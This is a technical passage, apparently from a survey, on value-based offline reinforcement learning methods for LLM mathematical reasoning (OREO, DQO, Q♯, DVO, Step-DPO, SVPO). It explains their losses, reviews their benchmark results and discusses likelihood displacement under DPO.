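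Language models need a KL penalty in place of PCL's entropy reward. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up called Trust-PCL had already used relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, in experiments on continuous control tasks. Wang and colleagues add $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward for each token. This gives the KL-penalised objective the same form as PCL's, so PCL's theorems also apply to it.

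### The two losses

Outcome rewards arrive only at the end of a solution, so OREO runs every window from the current token to the end. The value after the last token is zero, which leaves a single value in each equation. Write $R$ for the outcome reward, $T$ for the number of tokens and $\ell_i$ for the log-ratio of token $i$. The value network $V_\phi$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V_\phi(s_t) - R + \beta\sum_{i \ge t}\ell_i\Big)^2.$$

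Its target at each position is the reward minus the KL charge for the tokens still to come. The language model minimises nearly the same quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V_\phi(s_t) - R + \beta\,\ell_t + \text{sg}\Big[\beta\sum_{i>t}\ell_i\Big]\Big)^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient. The bracketed sum counts towards the size of the error, but training treats it as a constant, so each token's probability receives a gradient from only one squared term. Without the stop-gradient, the last token of a 300-token solution would receive gradients from 300 terms and the first token from only one, so late tokens would dominate the update.

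The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference policy over all next tokens, averaged over the positions in the solution. Wang and colleagues add it to stabilise training. It plausibly helps because a stored solution contains only one token per position, so the squared error constrains that token's probability but not how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens. The term also moves the optimum slightly away from the exact solution of the soft Bellman equation, though its weight $\alpha$ is only 0.01.

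### One update

Suppose training of the language model has just begun, and the data contain a solution from the A/B tree that opens with A and then fails. The model and the reference policy still assign the same probability to each token, so every log-ratio is zero and the target at every position is the reward, 0. Suppose also that the value network has already learned the usual chances of success, 0.5 at the start and 0.8 after A. Both predictions are too high for this solution, so the update lowers them. It also makes the solution's steps less likely, in proportion to the shortfall, which is 0.5 for the opening and 0.8 for the rest.

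A correct solution that opens with A receives +0.5 for the opening and +0.2 for the rest. Since 80% of the solutions that open with A are correct, the opening receives 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3 on average, which is its true advantage. In a failed solution, however, OREO penalises the good opening, just as GRPO does. A loss with one-step windows would compare the value after A with the value at the start, so it would credit the opening with +0.3 even when the solution fails. OREO's loss never uses the value of the next state. Its value network improves credit assignment in a more limited way, by setting a different baseline at each position. In a failed solution, the later steps receive −0.8 after A but only −0.2 after B.

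As training goes on, the model's probabilities move away from the reference policy's, and the log-ratios between them start to affect the targets. The updates shrink as the two sides of the soft Bellman equation get closer to equal.

### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Wang and colleagues tested OREO on two models. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the worked solutions of GSM8K and MATH, which have about 7,500 training problems each, and then sampled ten solutions per problem from it. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct had already been through extensive fine-tuning, so they went straight to sampling, with sixteen solutions per problem, and kept at most four correct and four wrong ones. DPO trained on pairs from the same samples, up to six per problem for the small model and ten for the large one. Rejection sampling, the simplest baseline, fine-tunes the model on its own correct solutions and discards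 the rest. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO beat the best baseline by 2.0 to 2.4 points in every column and came first on ALFWorld's household tasks. The leads are small for test sets of this size. The sampling error of each score is about 1.2 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, and 0.7 points on MATH, which has 5,000. Four leads in the same direction are more convincing than any one of them, but the table doesn't show how much the scores vary across repeated training runs.

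DPO may also have been at a disadvantage because it ran at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of OREO's. The best rate depends on the method and the data, so a higher one might not have helped. How DPO compares with supervised fine-tuning also varies between experiments. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with Qwen3-4B-Base, DPO averaged 47.9% over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 40.8% for supervised fine-tuning. With two other models, the two methods scored within a point of each other. The gap between OREO and DPO is therefore weaker evidence for OREO than the gap between OREO and rejection sampling, which used OREO's learning rate in the mathematics experiments.

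The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) notes that OREO needs more computation as solutions get longer, and that training the value network adds to this. For the 7B model, Wang and colleagues saved computation by training the value network with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights.

### Steps, whole answers and repeated rounds

OREO can treat a token, a reasoning step or the whole answer as one action. The whole-answer variant fits the policy only at the start of the solution:

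$$\mathcal{L}_\pi^{\text{resp}} = \Big(V_\phi(x) - R + \beta\,\ell_\theta(y)\Big)^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

Apart from the KL term and a constant factor, this is the loss of DRO, the earlier method with one value per prompt. It did worse than the token version on both mathematics datasets with the 1.5B model, even though Wang and colleagues chose the best of three settings of $\alpha$ for it. This comparison isolates the effect of values inside the solution better than the comparison with DPO does, because the data, the squared error and the use of single answers all stay the same.

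Regressing on one value per prompt does not seem to be enough by itself to beat DPO. A*-PO, a later method, first estimates the optimal value and then fits the policy to it (reviewed in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). Oh and colleagues tested an offline version of A*-PO on three models. It averaged 44.8% against DPO's 47.9% on Qwen3-4B-Base, and the two methods scored within half a point of each other on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The comparison did not include OREO.

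The step version did about as well as the token version, and slightly better on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that the value network's errors at individual tokens add noise to the policy's training. They kept the token version as the default because it doesn't require splitting solutions into steps.

They also repeated the whole procedure, using each newly trained model to generate the next round's data. OREO's accuracy rose over all three rounds on both datasets, while rejection sampling had begun to level off by the third. They attribute this to better models making new kinds of mistakes, which OREO can learn from but rejection sampling cannot. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by removing the failed solutions from OREO's later rounds.

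### Searching with the value network

OREO's value network can also guide the model when it solves new problems, whereas most methods that train a critic discard it after training. Wang and colleagues use it in a beam search over reasoning steps. The model proposes $B$ next steps for each of $B$ partial solutions, and the search keeps the $B$ candidates with the highest values out of the resulting $B^2$.

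With $B$ = 7, the search improved accuracy by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Both gains are about nine percentage points if greedy accuracy on the subset was close to the 52.5% on the full test set. The search generates seven candidate steps for every one it keeps, so some of the benefit may come from the extra sampling rather than the quality of the values.

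### Explicit and implicit values

*From r to Q* argued that a trained policy already contains values, because its scaled log-ratios equal the advantages when the soft Bellman equation holds everywhere. OREO produces two estimates of a step's advantage in the same training run, one from the value network and one from the policy. The explicit advantage is the value network's output after the step minus its output before the step. The implicit advantage is $\beta$ times the sum of the policy's log-ratios over the step.

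Wang and colleagues compare the value network's advantage estimates with the implicit ones on alternative next steps for the same partial solution. In a GSM8K problem, one candidate step states wrongly that "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80". The value network's estimate falls from 0.816 before the step to 0.385 after it, an advantage of −0.431. The implicit advantage is much smaller in magnitude, though it still ranks the correct step above the wrong one. In a harder MATH problem, only the value network ranks the correct step higher. These case studies show that the two estimates can differ, but not how often the value network's is more accurate.

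The proposed explanation is the softmax bottleneck. A language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens from one internal summary of the text so far, using a single linear layer followed by softmax, so it must score each token before processing it. The value network receives the text with the new step included and can use all its layers to evaluate the result.

The size of $\beta$ may account for part of the difference. OREO uses $\beta$ = 0.03, so an implicit advantage of −0.431 would require a log-ratio of about −14, making the step 1.7 million times less likely than under the reference policy. One or two passes through the data are unlikely to produce so large a change, with a further KL term limiting how far the model moves.

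The same arithmetic suggests that the value network had not learned the optimal soft values. At $\beta$ = 0.03, those values in the A/B tree would be 0.993 after A and 0.952 after B, because the best policy would almost always recover from a poor opening. If 0.385 were an optimal soft value, the reference policy would have had almost no chance of success. It makes more sense as an ordinary success rate, which the value loss produces while the log-ratios are small. In practice, OREO probably works much like a conventional method with a critic, even though its theory concerns the best policy.

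### Direct Q-function Optimization

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (October 2024) derives almost the same losses as OREO, but starts from soft actor-critic, a method that trains a policy, a value network and a separate action-value network. Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO) removes the action-value network by writing the action values in terms of the policy and the value network, $Q = \beta \log \pi_\theta + V_\phi$.

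The setting $\lambda$ in DQO controls how far the targets rely on the value network's estimates for later states. At $\lambda$ = 0, the target uses the value one token later. At $\lambda$ = 1, it uses only the actual result, and DQO's losses match OREO's, except that they omit the KL term and add importance weights. $\lambda$ = 1 worked best in the DQO paper's experiments. Relying more on the value estimates, by lowering $\lambda$ to 0.95, reduced Gemma 7B's GSM8K accuracy from 64.5% to 60.2%. One-step targets could avoid penalizing a good opening in a failed solution, but only if the value estimates are accurate.

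The two methods differ mainly in their use of importance weights. DQO applies importance sampling to whole solutions and caps each weight at about 2.7. The stated reason is that without the weights, the value network averages over the solutions in the dataset rather than those the current model would write. If the soft Bellman equation held exactly for every solution, the weights would make no difference. Until then, they determine which errors training reduces first. Removing them from the policy loss cut Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5% to less than 59%. So even though the equation is valid for old solutions, training on them without weights may still work poorly.

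The main experiments used 20 sampled solutions per problem and three models of about 7 billion parameters. One was a Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been fine-tuned to write long solutions. The figures are percentages correct with greedy decoding:

| Method | Long-solution Qwen, GSM8K | Long-solution Qwen, MATH | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen2, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 17.0 | 76.2 | 53.7 |
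| Rejection sampling | 82.0 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 21.7 | 84.2 | 57.5 |
| DPO | 82.0 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 23.2 | 85.4 | 58.7 |
| DRO | 79.9 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 24.6 | 86.7 | 58.5 |
| DQO | 83.0 | 74.2 | 64.5 | 24.9 | 88.0 | 59.1 |

On MATH, DQO, which estimates values within the solution, beat DRO, which does not, by 7.3 points with the long-solution model but by less than one point with the other two. This fits the idea that credit assignment matters more in longer solutions. However, rejection sampling, which assigns no credit to individual steps, also beat DRO by 4.5 points on the long-solution model, so longer solutions may favour DQO over DRO for other reasons.

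DQO took about 12 hours to train on the long solutions, compared with 8 for DPO and 1 for rejection sampling, although DQO could make up to five passes through its data and DPO made one.

The DQO paper also includes case studies of its value network. In one, the estimated value falls from 0.67 to 0.10 when a wrong equation appears in the solution. It later rises to 0.47, although the solution remains wrong. The examples come from the training set, so the network may have partly memorised how these solutions ended.

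Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in an appendix. No public code for DQO existed, so they wrote their own version and ran it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with OREO's training data. DQO scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH, while OREO scored 77.3% and 52.5%. This result would put DQO below rejection sampling on MATH, although DQO beat rejection sampling with all three models in its own paper. A competing group's reimplementation on one small model is not enough to show which method is better, especially since the losses are so similar that tuning could explain the gap.

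### Q♯: guiding a frozen model

OREO and DQO use values to change the language model's weights. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and uses a learned action-value function to adjust the model's output probabilities during generation. The best policy is a reweighted version of the reference policy, so accurate soft action values are enough to compute it.

These values are easier to learn than the soft Bellman equation suggests. Each value depends on the next, but in text the next state is certain, so one can substitute the equation into itself until only the final reward is left. With the reference-policy term left out of $Q^*$ and a 0/1 reward,

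$$Q^*(s,a) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s,a\big] = \beta \log\big(p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the reference policy reaches a correct answer after adding $a$. This is the calculation that gave 0.905 for step A. The network therefore only has to predict whether the frozen model will succeed from a given point, which is ordinary supervised learning. The target never moves, because the reference policy never changes, and one trained network serves for any $\beta$.

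The guided model produces partial solutions that the reference policy rarely writes, and the network's predictions must be accurate on those too. Q♯ therefore collects data in rounds. The guided model writes up to a random point, the reference policy finishes the solution, and the verifier scores the result. The network then trains on all the data collected so far. Zhou and colleagues found no major improvement after two rounds.

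An earlier method, controlled decoding, uses the ordinary value instead of the soft value the theory requires, so it multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{p/\beta}$. The difference is large when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the setting in most of the experiments, Q♯ gives A four times the weight of B and chooses A 80% of the time. Controlled decoding gives A about 400 times the weight of B and chooses A 99.8% of the time, so it moves much further from the reference policy.

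Controlled decoding can also choose the wrong branch. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, going left always earns 0.1, while going right earns 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. The ordinary values are 0.1 and 0.05, so controlled decoding goes left as $\beta$ approaches zero. The soft value accounts for a guided model's ability to pick the rewarding path after going right.

On mathematics, a value network with 1 billion parameters guided Llama models with 8 billion:

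| Model and test | Accuracy, unguided | Accuracy, controlled decoding | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL divergence, controlled decoding | KL divergence, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The gain over controlled decoding is 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 2.2 on the 500 MATH problems. KL divergence falls more clearly, by half or more in every row. The same small network raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. These experiments don't include any method that trains the language model, so they don't show whether guidance can replace training.

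A synthetic task compares Q♯ with policy-gradient and preference-optimisation methods. The model sees a graph in which several paths lead out from a central node, and has to write the path to a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches it to pick a first node at random and follow that path, which succeeds one time in five when there are five paths. REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method) and a variant of DPO did no better than this shortcut. DPO's accuracy fell to zero on two of the three graph types because it lowered the probability of correct and wrong paths alike. Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy, but so did controlled decoding, so the advantage on this task came from the separate value network and not from Q♯'s soft correction.

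Simple voting is a useful baseline for the mathematics results and for OREO's beam search. Taking the most common of eight answers from the unguided Llama 3.1 8B gave 57.0% on MATH, a gain of 13 points without any value network. Using Q♯'s network to select the best of the eight gave only 54.0%, while using it to weight the votes gave 59.2%. The network's scores therefore added some information to the vote but were not reliable enough to replace it.

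One design test by Zhou and colleagues is relevant to the softmax bottleneck. It compared a network that scores every possible next token at once, as a language model does, with one that reads each candidate token before scoring it. On validation problems, reading the candidate first raised the score from 81.4% to 82.3% on GSM8K and from 66.4% to 67.4% on MATH. The improvement fits the explanation that Wang and colleagues gave for their case studies, but it is only about one point. Replacing the squared error, which OREO also uses, with a loss designed for yes-or-no outcomes added one to two points.

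Scoring each candidate separately would be far too slow for a whole vocabulary, so Q♯ scores only the 20 tokens most likely under the reference policy and processes them together in one pass. Even so, its value network has to run for every token of every answer, whereas OREO's can be left out after training.

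## DVO: fitting the model to step values found by tree search

Direct Value Optimization (DVO), which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2025, estimates values with a tree search before training, whereas OREO learns them with a second network while the language model trains. DVO training therefore needs only the policy and the reference policy, as in DPO. The search tries several continuations from the same partial solution, so it can identify a good step even in a failed solution.

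### From final answers to step values

Zhang and colleagues first teach the model to write solutions in separate steps. The model writes 64 solutions to each of 10,000 MetaMath problems, following a prompt that asks for at most eight steps separated by blank lines. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the solutions with correct final answers.

Three rounds of DVO follow, each with 10,000 problems. In every round, the current model builds a tree for each problem by Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The prompt is the root of the tree, each node is a partial solution, and each branch adds one step. An iteration starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the next step with the highest score,

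$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')},$$

where $N$ counts how often the search has visited a node and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours steps that have led to correct answers. The other favours steps that the model considers likely but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a node that it can extend, it adds the model's most probable next steps as new branches. Once a branch reaches a final answer, the verifier scores it, and the result travels back up the tree. Each node's value becomes the average of the values below it, weighted by visits:

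$$\hat V(s) = \frac{\sum_a N(s')\,\big(r(s,a) + \hat V(s')\big)}{\sum_a N(s')}.$$

The search runs for up to 80 iterations, with at most five next steps at each node and a maximum depth of eight steps. A complete tree of that size would have about 390,000 endings, so the search covers very little of it. The search visits nodes near the root many times, but it may visit a node near the end only once, and that node's value is then the score of one attempt.

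From each tree, the researchers select up to four correct and four incorrect solutions. Each step in these solutions has an estimated value before and after it.

### The loss

DVO fits each step's log-ratio to the change in value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DVO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(a \mid s) - \big[r(s,a) + \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\big]\big)^2\Big].$$

This is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation for a single step. Zhang and colleagues derive it from soft Q-learning, which trains the action value of a step to match the reward plus the value of the next state. Following *From r to Q*, they write that action value as $\beta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + V_\theta(s)$. A language model's probabilities do not determine $V_\theta(s)$, so the researchers replace it with the search's estimate for that state. Both state values in the loss are then fixed, and training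 changes only the log-ratio.

DVO gives each step its own target, so it needs no pairs. Unlike OREO, it still credits a good opening when the solution fails. If a solution from the A/B tree opens with A and then goes wrong, DVO's target is +0.3 for the opening and −0.8 for the rest.

### Ordinary values in a soft equation

The soft Bellman equation requires the soft values of the best policy, but the search averages outcomes, which gives the ordinary values of roughly the current policy. Zhang and colleagues use the plain reward in the search because, they argue, the policy's entropy term cancels the KL term. The two terms do cancel in the current policy's soft values as long as that policy matches the reference, but the resulting values are still the current policy's, not the best policy's.

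As a result, no policy can meet all of DVO's targets. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the targets of +0.3 and −0.3 imply the following probabilities for the opening steps:

$$0.5\,e^{0.3/0.5} = 0.911 \ \text{for A}, \qquad 0.5\,e^{-0.3/0.5} = 0.274 \ \text{for B}.$$

They add up to 1.185. After A, the target for a correct ending alone implies a probability of 1.19. The identity that *From r to Q* used to explain falling log-ratios also explains why these values exceed 1. The log-ratio of any changed policy must have a negative average over the reference policy's choices, whereas ordinary advantages average zero.

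The policy that minimises the squared loss is a compromise. If the training data contains equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from this tree, A and B appear equally often, and the loss is lowest when the model chooses A 74% of the time. The best policy chooses it 73% of the time, so the error hardly matters here. It matters more at $\beta$ = 0.1, the setting in the DVO experiments, where the loss is lowest at 98% but the best policy chooses A only 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues showed that controlled decoding overshoots for the same reason. However, a short DVO training run may stop long before the loss reaches its minimum.

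The search also visits promising branches more often, which raises its averages. If three quarters of the visits go through A, the estimate at the start is 0.65 instead of 0.5, and the target for A falls from +0.3 to +0.15. The uneven visits move the estimate towards the value of a better policy, but how far depends on the search settings and not on $\beta$.

One could convert the success rates into soft values using the formula behind Q♯, with little extra computation. This would make the targets consistent if the rates were exact, but it could also magnify the noise of a small search. At $\beta$ = 0.1, a success rate of 0 gives a soft value of 0, and a rate of 0.1 gives 0.77. Eighty iterations are too few to distinguish such rates reliably deep in the tree, so ordinary averages may be safer.

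### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Zhang and colleagues compare DVO with rejection sampling, DPO, KTO and Step-DPO. The last of these applies DPO to pairs of single steps, as Lai, Tian and colleagues proposed in *Step-DPO* (2024). The scores are percentages correct, averaged over three test runs:

| Method | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, MATH | Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | Llama 3 70B, MATH |
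|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.4 | 44.4 | 74.6 | 22.5 | 85.4 | 34.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 81.0 | 44.1 | 75.6 | 23.4 | 86.3 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 46.0 | 75.3 | 22.3 | 82.7 | 32.6 |
| KTO | 83.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 24.1 | 86.5 | 35.8 |
| Step-DPO | 82.0 | 45.7 | 76.6 | 23.3 | 87.7 | 36.7 |
| DVO | 85.2 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 26.5 | 90.7 | 40.3 |

DVO comes first in every column of the paper's table. It leads the best rival by 2.2, 4.0 and 3.0 points on GSM8K and by 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6 points on MATH. These leads are larger than the sampling error of the test sets. The paper's text reports larger MATH leads for the two Llama models than the table shows.

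None of the methods used human preference labels. The DPO pairs came from the search trees, with a correct solution preferred over a wrong one, and the Step-DPO pairs came from the trees' step values. The experiment therefore compares ways of using automatic labels. It does not test whether automatic labels are better than human ones, although the paper presents not needing human annotation as a main benefit of DVO.

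The comparison may have favoured DVO in two ways. First, all methods used the same learning rate and $\beta$ = 0.1, which was the best setting for DVO in a separate test, whereas Lai and colleagues had used 0.4 or 0.5 for Step-DPO. Second, the methods may have trained on different data. DVO trained for three rounds, with new trees from the improved model each time, but the paper's appendix describes the training data for the comparison as a sample from the first round. The paper does not make clear whether the other methods also received new data in later rounds.

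The Llama models also started from low scores. Lai and colleagues list 79.6% on GSM8K and 30.0% on MATH for the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, and 93.0% and 50.4% for the 70B version. After three rounds of DVO, the 70B model was still 2.3 points below its original score on GSM8K and 10.1 below on MATH. The 8B model was one point above its original score on GSM8K and 3.5 below on MATH. Fine-tuning on the step format may have weakened the models somewhat, or the tests may have been stricter, since prompts and sampling settings affect such scores. Part of DVO's gain on the Llama models could therefore be lost performance that they regained. This is less of a concern for DeepSeekMath, which finished 2.3 points above the 82.9% that Lai and colleagues list for it on GSM8K and 0.8 above the 46.8% they list on MATH.

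### Which parts of DVO matter

The ablations all used Llama 3 8B or left the model unspecified, and the paper reports them as charts. One replaced the search values with those of a network that started as a copy of Llama 3 8B, learned to predict the final reward from every step of the model's solutions, and stayed fixed while the policy trained. The search values gave better accuracy. The amount of search complicates this result, because a tree with up to 80 iterations per problem requires much more generation than the ten solutions per problem that OREO used with its smaller model. A network trained on far more solutions might have done better.

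Running the search for fewer iterations gave worse values and a worse model, and more than 40 iterations generally gave better results. GSM8K needed more accurate values than MATH, perhaps because the differences between steps are smaller in easy problems.

Another ablation treated the whole answer as one action. It did worse than step-level DVO, in line with OREO's results for its own whole-answer variant. It still beat DPO, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to learning from values instead of preferences. However, whole-answer DVO uses only the value at the prompt, so its loss is the same as DRO's, except that the search supplies that value instead of a network. This loss also gives every answer a finite target, which DPO lacks, and that could also explain the improvement over DPO. A comparison with IPO, which has a finite target but learns from pairs, would have helped to separate the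 two explanations.

### Tree search after DVO

DVO builds all the trees for a round before it updates the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two stages, and later work has done so. *DeepSearch* (2025) runs Monte Carlo tree search inside reinforcement learning with a verifier. It reports an average of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than training for longer. TreePO, which Yang and colleagues describe in their survey, branches where the model is uncertain and estimates advantages for segments of the solution. Its branches reuse the computation for shared text, which reduces the computation needed for generation by up to 43%. Yang and colleagues still consider search during training a largely open research area.

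*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that when a model used an AlphaZero-style search to answer GSM8K problems, accuracy fell beyond a moderate number of simulations. The cause was the rule for choosing which step to explore, and with a different rule, accuracy improved steadily as simulations increased. DVO chooses steps with a formula from the same family, but it uses the search to produce training values rather than answers, so the result is only a reason to doubt that a much longer search would keep improving those values.

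### Turning step scores into pairs

Other researchers had already applied preference optimisation to single steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes tree-search values and a stronger model's judgement as the two main sources of step pairs.

Lai and colleagues rely on judgement. They collect wrong solutions and have a person or GPT-4 find the first mistake in each. The model then continues from just before the mistake, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the correct answer becomes the preferred step. In one problem, which asks for a remainder after division by 12, the model wrote three correct steps and then claimed that −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30, when the sum is 15. Ordinary DPO would penalise all the steps of that solution, including the three correct ones. Step-DPO penalises only the fourth:

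$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(a_w \mid s) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(a_l \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $s$ is the correct part of the solution, $a_w$ the preferred next step and $a_l$ the mistaken one.

A step can be valid and still have a low value. For example, steps A and B in the tree could both be valid, but B could lead to a longer calculation in which the model usually makes a mistake. A judge looking for mistakes would find the later mistake and never compare A with B, while a search would show that A is the better first step.

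Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, use search values. Their method (SVPO) builds up to ten trees per problem, with rewards of 1 for correct and −1 for wrong answers. At each level, it takes the highest-valued step that leads to a correct answer and pairs it with steps that do not. SVPO also adds a small value output to the language model. If $\Delta_\pi$ is the scaled gap in log-ratios between the two options and $\Delta_V$ the gap in predicted values, the loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

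$$-\log \sigma(\Delta_\pi), \qquad \max(0,\ \gamma - \Delta_V), \qquad \big(\Delta_\pi - \text{sg}[\Delta_V]\big)^2.$$

The first term is DPO's loss. The second trains the value output to score the preferred option higher by at least a margin $\gamma$. The squared term resembles DVO's loss because it pulls the policy's gap towards the size of the value gap.

Step pairs usually beat whole-answer pairs, though not by much. The table shows accuracy on MATH, with SVPO's squared term left out to make the comparison closer:

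| Experiment | Model | Before preference training | DPO on whole answers | DPO on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Step-DPO | Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| SVPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 56.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| DVO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| DVO | Llama 3 8B | 22.5 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| DVO | Llama 3 70B | 34.9 | 32.6 | 36.7 |

Rows from different experiments are not comparable. The SVPO model, for instance, could run Python code. Adding the squared term raised its score from 58.3% to 59.5%, a surprisingly large effect for a term weighted at only 0.001.

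A single step pair leaves out the size of the difference, but in principle many pairs together could preserve it. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, argue that DPO on suitable step pairs is equivalent to reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. *GPO* (2025) gives a version of this result in which the best policy maximises

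$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; e^{A(s_t,a_t)/\beta}\Big].$$

In the A/B tree with $\beta$ = 0.5, this policy chooses A 77% of the time, which matches DVO's targets after they are rescaled to add up to 1. For DPO to learn this policy, the preference labels must vary across comparisons of the same two steps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would have to beat B in 65% of comparisons, and a step with a success rate of 0.8 would have to beat one with 0.79 in barely more than half. SVPO's labels do not vary because it always prefers the step with the higher value.

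Setlur and colleagues nonetheless found a large benefit from choosing pairs at critical steps. They look for the point in a wrong solution after which the model's continuations usually fail, and use the solution up to that point as the rejected answer. Ordinary DPO improved little as they added problems, whereas the step version did about as well as training only on correct solutions to eight times as many problems. Knowing where a solution went wrong may therefore provide much of the benefit, even without the size of the error.

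The clearest evidence that the size matters comes from using SVPO's value output to guide a beam search. When the value output learned from both pairs and search values, keeping three partial solutions instead of one raised GSM8K accuracy from 85.9% to 86.5%. When it learned from pairs alone, keeping three lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 82.1%. On MATH, the search with three partial solutions scored 67.2% with both kinds of training and 56.7% with pairs alone, which is below the 59.5% that the model reached without search. Chen and colleagues explain that pairs mostly teach the model to rank continuations of the same text, whereas a search that keeps several partial solutions must compare steps that follow different text. This supports the argument for a common scale, but only for a value function that guides a search, not for the policy itself.

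Several methods restore some of the information that preference pairs leave out. *CPL* (2024) adds the difference in estimated advantage to the DPO loss, so that a large gap counts for more than a small one. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses rewards for all the steps instead of training only on the first mistake. *Step-KTO* (2025) drops pairs and labels each step as good or bad. After one round, it scored 59.4% on 500 MATH problems, against 56.8% for the paper's own version of Step-DPO, but the sampling error is about two points.

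### The falling probability of preferred answers

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the scaled log-ratios of correct solutions during training. These rose under DVO but fell under DPO, even as the gap between correct and wrong solutions grew. The difference arises because DPO's loss depends only on the gap, whereas DVO's gives each solution its own target. DPO's loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, provided that the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. DVO's step targets for a solution add up to the final reward minus the value at the start, which is positive for every correct solution unless the model already solves the problem every time.

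*From r to Q* traced the fall under DPO to fine-tuning the reference policy on preferred answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that this cannot fully explain it. They call the fall likelihood displacement and reproduce it with a single prompt and one-word answers, including in models without prior fine-tuning. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

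Razin and colleagues attribute the fall to the two answers being too similar. DPO moves the model's internal representation in the direction that separates the preferred answer from the rejected one. "No" and "Never" mean nearly the same thing, so what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may point more towards "Yes" than towards "No". For longer answers, they measure similarity by the inner product of the two answers' summed representations, minus the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. Pairs that scored high on this measure contributed most to the fall.

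Correct and wrong solutions to the same mathematics problem often share notation, method and many calculations, so they may be especially prone to this effect, though Razin and colleagues did not test mathematics in these experiments. Accuracy need not suffer if the lost probability moves to other correct solutions. However, *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that it can move to answers unlike any in the training data, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which most of it goes to the answer that was already most likely under the model. *DPO-Shift* (2025) observed the fall in probability on test data as well as training data.

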